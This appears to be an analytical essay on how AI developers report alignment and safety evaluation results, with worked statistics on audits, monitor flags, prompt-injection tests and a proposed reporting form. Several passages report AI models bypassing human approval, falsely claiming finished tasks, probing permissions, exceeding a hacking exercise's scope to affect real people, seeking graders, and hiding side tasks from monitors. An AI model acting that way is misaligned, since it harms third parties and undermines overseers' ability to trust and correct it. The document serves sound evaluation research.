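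Anthropic interprets its prompt injection results more carefully in the same kind of setting. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. Anthropic calls this difference "not distinguishable from noise". But it treats the improvement over Fable 5 as real, because the attacker succeeded against that model 70 times.

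The attacker succeeded 70 times against Fable 5 and twice against Fable 5.1, but all 70 successes came from six scenarios. If Fable 5.1 did better in those six and equally well in the rest, a sign test across scenarios gives a p-value of 0.03. If the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in just one scenario where it had failed against Fable 5, the p-value rises to 0.125. The evidence favours Fable 5.1, but much less strongly than 2,800 attempts per model would suggest.

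### The automated behavioural audit

Anthropic's broadest comparison is its automated behavioural audit. An investigator model receives one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and probes the model under test. It can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, or give the model real tools on isolated computers. It can also rewind and start again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. A separate judge model scores the session out of ten on each of several dozen dimensions. Two investigator models each ran the conversation scenarios, for a total of about 4,100 sessions per model tested.

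The judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, even dimensions that have little to do with the scenario. For example, a session about personal finances gets a score for political propaganda. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, and Anthropic says they are useful mainly for comparing models.

Anthropic calls the new model a "slight regression" from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and an improvement on Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It shows the scores as bars with 95% intervals but doesn't print the values. If audit scores vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between two models is roughly 0.07 points. Correlation between pairs of sessions based on the same scenario could raise this to at most about 0.09. A difference that is slight on a ten-point scale can therefore still be far too large to be explained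 by chance.

The regression seems credible for one kind of behaviour, cooperation with users who want to do harm. The audit found that the new model did this slightly more than Opus 5 and more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Two separate tests support this finding, since the new model also scored lower on harmful requests without a system prompt and refused fewer harmful computer tasks. However, it did better on the malicious coding prompts.

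The results for the model's behaviour on its own initiative are mixed. It was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a step that needs human approval. But it ignored explicit constraints less often, was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task, and probed its permissions less when unprompted. A company that uses the model for unattended coding might reasonably prefer it to Opus 5 on these results. The charts cover about 60 dimensions, so chance alone would produce about three false alarms, and small differences on single dimensions deserve little weight.

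An average score can't show whether a change comes from many sessions or from a few bad ones. The average would rise by 0.09 points if one session in 100 went from a score of 1 to a score of 10, or if every session got worse by 0.09 points. Counting the sessions above a fixed severity would distinguish the two cases.

The comparison also depends on which earlier model is used. Anthropic had described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit, which made it an unusually demanding baseline for any successor. For a customer moving from Mythos 5, the same results show an improvement.

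Anthropic also audited Fable 5.1 as released, with its safety filters on, in about 720 scenarios. The released system was slightly less aligned than the model alone, because the filters passed some requests to older models, which answered ones that Fable 5.1 would have refused. This comparison used fewer sessions than the main audit, so its confidence intervals are probably more than twice as wide.

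Dangerous behaviour can also be common in settings that the audit barely covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 with internet access enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The 95% interval for that rate is 11% to 35%, so the behaviour was too common in this setting for the audit's size to explain why it was missed.

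Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators found such incidents and its own evaluations did not. It has since added scenarios about escaping from test environments. It lists remaining blind spots, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that can't be completed without breaking the rules.

### Half as many flags for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's main alignment comparison is simpler to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra as by GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation on internal coding tasks described earlier. The counts were 34 and 73. Because both models did the same 54,218 tasks, the ratio of their rates is the ratio of the counts:

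rate ratio = 34/73 = 0.47

standard error of ln(rate ratio) = √(1/34 + 1/73) = 0.21

95% interval = 0.47 × e^(±1.96 × 0.21) = 0.31 to 0.70

The calculation uses logarithms because the uncertainty in a ratio is roughly symmetrical on a log scale. If the flags are independent, Astra's rate is between 30% and 69% lower than Sol's. The precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on the number of flags, 107, even though the number of tasks is huge.

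Using the same tasks for both models probably makes the result a little more precise. If 17 of Astra's 34 flags were on tasks where Sol was also flagged, the interval would narrow to between 0.33 and 0.65.

Related tasks widen the interval. Many internal tasks could come from the same project, and one awkward permission setting might cause several flags. If flags came in groups of four, the 107 flags would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 0.21 and 1.05. Chance doesn't explain the difference unless the grouping is that heavy. OpenAI could rule that out by reporting how many projects or users the flagged tasks came from.

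The monitor is a bigger concern, because it may catch a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. In the earlier example, a fall in that share from 90% to 42% cancelled the improvement. A fall to 63% would be enough to make the improvement uncertain, because the upper end of the interval would reach 1. False alarms can instead make the improvement look smaller than it is. If the monitor wrongly flagged three tasks in 10,000 for each model, about 16 flags in each count would be false, and the ratio for genuine misbehaviour would be closer to 0.3.

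A severity category with no flags provides much less information than these counts. If neither model had a flag in the most serious category, the rule of three would give an upper bound for each model of about one serious incident in 18,000 tasks, or one in 9,000 if the monitor caught only half of such cases. At the higher rate, a company whose agents did a million similar tasks a day could have more than 100 serious incidents daily, and this would still be consistent with the test results.

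OpenAI added a similar warning to the Astra card six days after publication, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to weigh the result alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

In a post on the path to Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. About 20 independent requests per model would be enough to distinguish a gap that wide from chance. The number of distinct jailbreaks matters more than the number of requests, as does whether OpenAI found those jailbreaks by attacking Sol or earlier models, which would exaggerate Astra's lead.

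### Whether the methods would notice a higher risk

System cards also inform a company's overall judgement of risk, which is harder to check than any one score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks that judgement into claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments on deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment.

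METR, the evaluation organisation, reviewed this part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

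The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was itself "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. The reviewers say Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

Their doubt is about the statistical power of a whole assessment rather than of one benchmark. As with a single red-teaming procedure, the absence of an alarm means little unless the assessment would usually raise one for a dangerous model. Anthropic could check this by running the assessment on reference models that it had deliberately misaligned.

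Recent history supports the reviewers. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to its own behavioural scores. Limited ability also provides less reassurance with each release. Anthropic found the new model among its most capable at completing side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

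Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Anthropic partly addresses this by not sharing tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs between its alignment evaluations and its training, except where it says otherwise. In its September update to the Astra card, OpenAI likewise clarified which evaluations it had built after training.

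These precautions guard against a model memorising the test, but they are less effective against a model that has learned to look for a grader anywhere. Early in the final, reward-based stage of training, the new Claude model mentioned a grader in most of the longer coding episodes, even though the prompts hadn't mentioned one. In training on alignment and harmlessness, it still did so about 5% of the time at the end. Anthropic doesn't think most of these mentions led the model to game the grader.

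### What changed by November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and kept its rating of misalignment risk at "low". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sections of the system card on impossible tasks, escapes from test environments, and testing by the UK AI Security Institute. These sections suggest that Anthropic had worked on some of the gaps it admitted in September.

Anthropic also began to report evaluation awareness in a way that lets readers compare models. For Fable 5.1, it described patterns in the model's internal activity, which it had searched mainly in transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, most of them from an early version. Such examples can show that a behaviour exists, but not whether it has become more common. For Mythos 5.2, it reported the share of audit transcripts in which the model's awareness of a test affected a choice it made,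 and gave the same measure for three earlier models.

Even so, cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the true prevalence unclear. The uncertainty in each percentage also depends on how many transcripts it is based on. With 4,100 independent transcripts per model, the eight-point rise since Mythos 5.1 would have a margin of error of about two points. With 200, the margin would be nearly ten points, and the rise could be noise.

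More frequent releases can make a gradual decline in safety scores harder to notice. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card, along with October updates to two smaller models. If a company compares each update only with the one before and accepts a decline of up to half a point, scores could fall by up to two points over four updates, even though each update passes the test. Anthropic lists several older models in each table, which makes this drift visible, as it did for the harmful requests above.

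System cards still often omit the thresholds that would change a company's decision. In a biology exercise for the Fable 5.2 card, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.2 hadn't reached its next level of biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

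## What an alignment evaluation should report

A useful report starts with the number that would change the company's mind, which the company should write down before the test. Mowshowitz asked what that number was for the biology exercise. The report then gives the counts and intervals, which readers otherwise have to reconstruct from rounded percentages, and replaces words like "improved" and "comparable" with verdicts that follow fixed rules.

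### A form for one comparison

The form below has ten entries and a verdict. The example entries are for two invented models, C (already in service) and D (its planned successor). A company would complete one form for each claim it wants to make.

| Entry | Models C and D |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim and smallest difference of concern | D's harm rate on single-message harmful requests is no more than 0.5 points above C's. The company fixed both before testing D. |
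| 2. Unit, events and trials | One response to each prompt. C failed on 30 of 2,000 prompts and D on 38 of 2,000. |
| 3. Paired difference with 95% interval | D's harm rate is 0.40 points higher (−0.21 to +1.01). |
| 4. Clustering | 400 templates with five prompts each. The paired differences have a correlation of 0.05 within templates, and the interval allows for this. |
| 5. Minimum detectable difference | 0.87 points (two-sided, 80% power) |
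| 6. Judge error | People removed the false alarms. The judge caught 184 of 200 known harmful responses from C and 178 of 200 from D. |
| 7. Items that separate the models | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%). Only C failed on 12 and only D on 20. |
| 8. Saturation | Near the ceiling but still usable. C failed often enough for an improvement to show, and a deliberately weakened model passed only 83%. |
| 9. Changes in conditions | None in prompts, judge, system prompt or dates. Filters were off. D always reasons, so C ran with reasoning on. |
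| 10. Number of comparisons | 13: this one, which the company chose in advance as its main result, and 12 policy areas with a Holm correction |
| Verdict | Not resolved |

A typical system card would report only that C scored 98.5% and D 98.1%, and might describe them as comparable. The form shows that D could be slightly safer than C or one point more harmful, and that the test was too small to reliably detect the half-point rise the company was worried about. The judge also missed slightly more of D's harmful responses than of C's, and correcting for this raises the estimated difference from 0.4 points to 0.5.

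Fixing the first entry in advance is a form of pre-registration, which means recording a study's plan before collecting the data. Kaur points out that medicine came to require it, along with adequate statistical power, after failures such as thalidomide. Proposals for AI differ on the deadline. Kaur wants companies to register harm categories, target rates, sampling plans and decision criteria before they make deployment decisions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US and the UK, sets an earlier deadline in *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they start setting up the model for testing. The earlier deadline is safer because a company that has seen the results but not yet decided on release can still pick criteria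 that its model meets.

Companies rarely publish the counts in the second entry, though doing so takes no extra work. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents in July 2026, Kaur found only one endpoint (measured outcome) with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published exact counts for a few tests, including the flags for GPT-6 Astra, but percentages without counts are still common.

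### Four verdicts

The rules use the 95% interval for the change in harm rate from the old model to the new one, and a margin equal to the smallest difference of concern:

- Equivalent within the stated margin: the whole interval lies inside the margin on both sides of zero.
- Resolved better: the whole interval lies below zero, and it extends beyond the margin.
- Resolved worse: the whole interval lies above zero, and it extends beyond the margin.
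- Not resolved: anything else.

The first three verdicts also require that no known systematic error could plausibly overturn them. If a judge's leniency towards D could explain all of D's lead, the verdict is "not resolved", however narrow the interval. A claim of equivalence needs evidence that the test can detect a difference, so the form includes the weakened model's score.

An interval can exclude zero and still lie inside the margin. If D's harm rate were between 0.1 and 0.4 points higher than C's, the verdict would be "equivalent within half a point", but the report should add that D is measurably worse.

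The verdict does not depend on the minimum detectable difference. An observed difference smaller than that can still be statistically significant, as MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains. If D's harm rate had been 0.7 points higher than C's, the interval would have excluded zero, even though the minimum detectable difference is 0.87 points.

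Under these rules, two results that Anthropic called comparable would be reported differently. Fable 5.1's score on disordered eating would be "resolved worse" unless the translated versions of each prompt are strongly correlated. Its tie with Mythos 5 on 112 harmful computer tasks would be "not resolved" for any margin below about nine points.

### How published proposals differ

Miller recommends tables that list the number of questions and clusters, with a standard error beneath each score. For each pair of models, he also recommends reporting the difference between their scores, its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the scores. In his example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, the only difference whose interval excludes zero is Galleon's lead of 2.5 points in mathematics. A reader who saw only the scores would probably prefer Dreadnought, because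 it leads on the other two benchmarks.

Miller's tables leave out judge errors and changes in conditions, which can matter more than chance in a safety comparison. Kaur's template has 22 fields, but none for the judge's error rates. It also has none for the predecessor's result, because it is designed for a test in which a single model never fails. Unlike the form above, it does include how well a result holds up when testers rephrase the prompts or try unfamiliar attacks, and the strongest claim that the test supports. A company whose new model has no failures should report both.

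The proposals disagree most about how to calculate uncertainty. Miller uses the normal approximation, Kaur prefers exact intervals, and Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, favour hierarchical models. The International Network accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalents. NIST holds that no single formula suits every evaluation and asks evaluators to state which statistical model they chose and what it assumes. For two models that rarely fail, publishing the paired counts matters more than choosing among these methods. A reader who has the counts and the template each prompt came from can apply any of the methods.

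Official guidance is still voluntary and incomplete. NIST released a draft in January 2026 and describes it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. The International Network built on that draft in its own guide, which the UK institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026). The guide recommends doing power analysis where possible, checking for saturation, giving each change to a test a version number, and validating AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

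But the guide is mainly about tests of ability. It leaves out tests of refusals and other safeguards, agent tasks, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, which together make up most of a safety comparison. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for when a company may call a new model safer. NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22, covers tests of how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

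Two of the International Network's recommendations could harm a close comparison if a company applied them without thought. The guide requires the same judge and scoring rules for every model but allows different prompts and settings to bring out each model's best performance. Allowing this makes sense for dangerous abilities, where the company wants to know the worst a model could do. For ordinary behaviour, different prompts and settings would make it hard to tell whether a change in score came from the model or the test.

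The guide also suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of a benchmark's items to tune the test and keeping the rest for the final result, so that the test isn't tuned to the items that produce the score. With 400 prompts, that would leave only 80 to 120 for comparing the models, far too few when failures are rare. The guide acknowledges in a footnote that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. A company that has nothing to tune should use every prompt for the comparison.

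Tests of dangerous abilities have a more specific standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It covers uncertainty, the number of runs, and whether anyone compared an AI judge with human graders or other AI judges. It also covers what results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what would falsify the company's conclusion, and whether the company registered those conditions in advance. This comes closest to answering Mowshowitz. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, also recommends reporting release thresholds, 95% intervals and the agreement between judges.

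Miller's tables, Kaur's template and the STREAM checklist all omit the number of comparisons made. A company could therefore follow any of them and still publish only the best of 40 results.

### What the law requires

No frontier AI law in force in 2026 appears to require a margin of error on a safety score. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the accompanying Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

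The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network's guide. A company could hardly demonstrate these without estimating uncertainty, but the requirement doesn't mention intervals or standard errors. The Code also recognises that companies will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art". Official guidance now recommends reporting uncertainty, so a regulator could reasonably argue that the state of the art includes it.

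The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies to bring in independent evaluators unless they can't find any or the model is already proven comparably safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the judgement of comparable safety rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. If "comparable" meant only that a test found no significant difference, a company could qualify for the exemption more easily by running a smaller test, which is less likely to detect a difference. Regulators should therefore ask for equivalence within a stated margin.

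METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers two sets of rules alongside companies' own policies. One of them, California's Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. It doesn't set a statistical standard for those assessments.

### Acting on an unresolved result

The company should first check how much worse the new model could be. In the example of models A and B, the paired interval allowed for a rise in harm of at most 0.2 points. With a margin of half a point, the company could release B, although it couldn't claim that B was safer. D's harm rate could be one point higher than C's, so the company needs to do more.

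The company should run a larger test if it can. Detecting a half-point rise with 80% power would take about 6,000 prompts, if the new prompts resembled the old ones. The interval would then extend about 0.35 points either side of the estimate. The company should use new prompts and analyse them separately, because adding prompts to the original 2,000 and stopping at the first favourable result would raise the false-alarm rate above 5%.

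If the harm is too rare for any feasible test to measure, the company needs other evidence, such as results from a red-team procedure with a known detection rate or from a simulation of deployment. An unresolved result does not justify removing a filter or giving the model wider permissions, so the company should keep its existing safeguards in the meantime.

Whether to release the model while the question is open depends on the costs of the two errors. If the company knew nothing else about C and D, the test would leave about a 37% chance that D's harm rate is more than half a point higher. Suppose a needless delay costs one unit. Delaying then has an expected loss of 0.63, the chance that the delay is needless. Releasing has an expected loss of 0.37 times the cost of putting an unacceptably worse model into service:

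| Cost of releasing a worse model | Expected loss from releasing D | With a filter that stops 95% of the harm | Expected loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mild insults) | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 20 (self-harm) | 7.5 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 (weapons) | 370 | 19 | 0.63 |

For mild insults, the company can release D without the filter, which would also block harmless requests. For self-harm, it should release D only with the filter on. For weapons, the filter isn't enough, so the company should delay the release until further evidence lowers the 37% chance to about 2%.

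These losses are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. The filter might also miss exactly the failures that are new in D. But a company that releases a model after an unresolved test has already made a judgement about the losses, even if it hasn't written it down. Kaur's template includes the ratio of the two losses and the odds the company started from, so outsiders can dispute them.

The EU Code leaves this judgement largely to the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign it base release decisions on whether they consider the risks acceptable.

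### Objections to fuller reporting

Companies may object that they lack the time and money for this before a release. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that teams often test models under intense time pressure, but they see this as a reason to use a standard template, because a template reduces errors and saves people from deciding each time what to report. Most of the form uses data the company already holds, and running 6,000 single-message prompts is cheap for a frontier developer.

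The objection is stronger for agents. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said that solving a single agent task often costs hundreds of dollars. At $200 a task, running two models on 6,000 tasks each would cost $2.4 million. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends running the most rigorous and costly evaluations on only some models. A company that runs a small test to save money can still report it honestly, as long as it accepts that the verdict will likely be "not resolved". The STREAM checklist also includes how long a company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, which would let readers see when the schedule had limited the analysis.

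Detailed reports could also help attackers. Publishing working jailbreaks would help them, and a precise breakdown of the topics on which a model fails most might too. Counts, intervals and judge error rates for a broad category reveal much less. A company can publish item-level results under code numbers without revealing the prompts. If some details are too sensitive even for that, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

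A more serious objection is that careful intervals give false precision when most of the error is systematic. NIST observes that many AI evaluations don't specify precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurements are valid. An interval of 0.6 points either side means little if the new model recognises the test and the old one doesn't. The form can't fix that, but it can make the problem harder to overlook, because the entries on the judge and the test conditions appear beside the interval and can give readers reason to disregard it. Companies should also report how large an error would cancel the result, such as how far a monitor's catch rate would have to fall. Readers can then judge whether an error of that size is plausible, even if nobody has measured it.

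A company that sets its own margin has an incentive to choose a wide one, so it should publish the calculation behind the margin before the test. An outside body could also set margins for the most serious harms. Comparing each new model with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal small declines that add up.

A company gains less from choosing a wide margin if it publishes the interval. The narrowest margin that would make C and D equivalent is just over one point, which is the end of the interval farthest from zero. If the company had chosen a margin of two points and declared the models equivalent, any reader could see that the data would not show equivalence with a margin of half a point.
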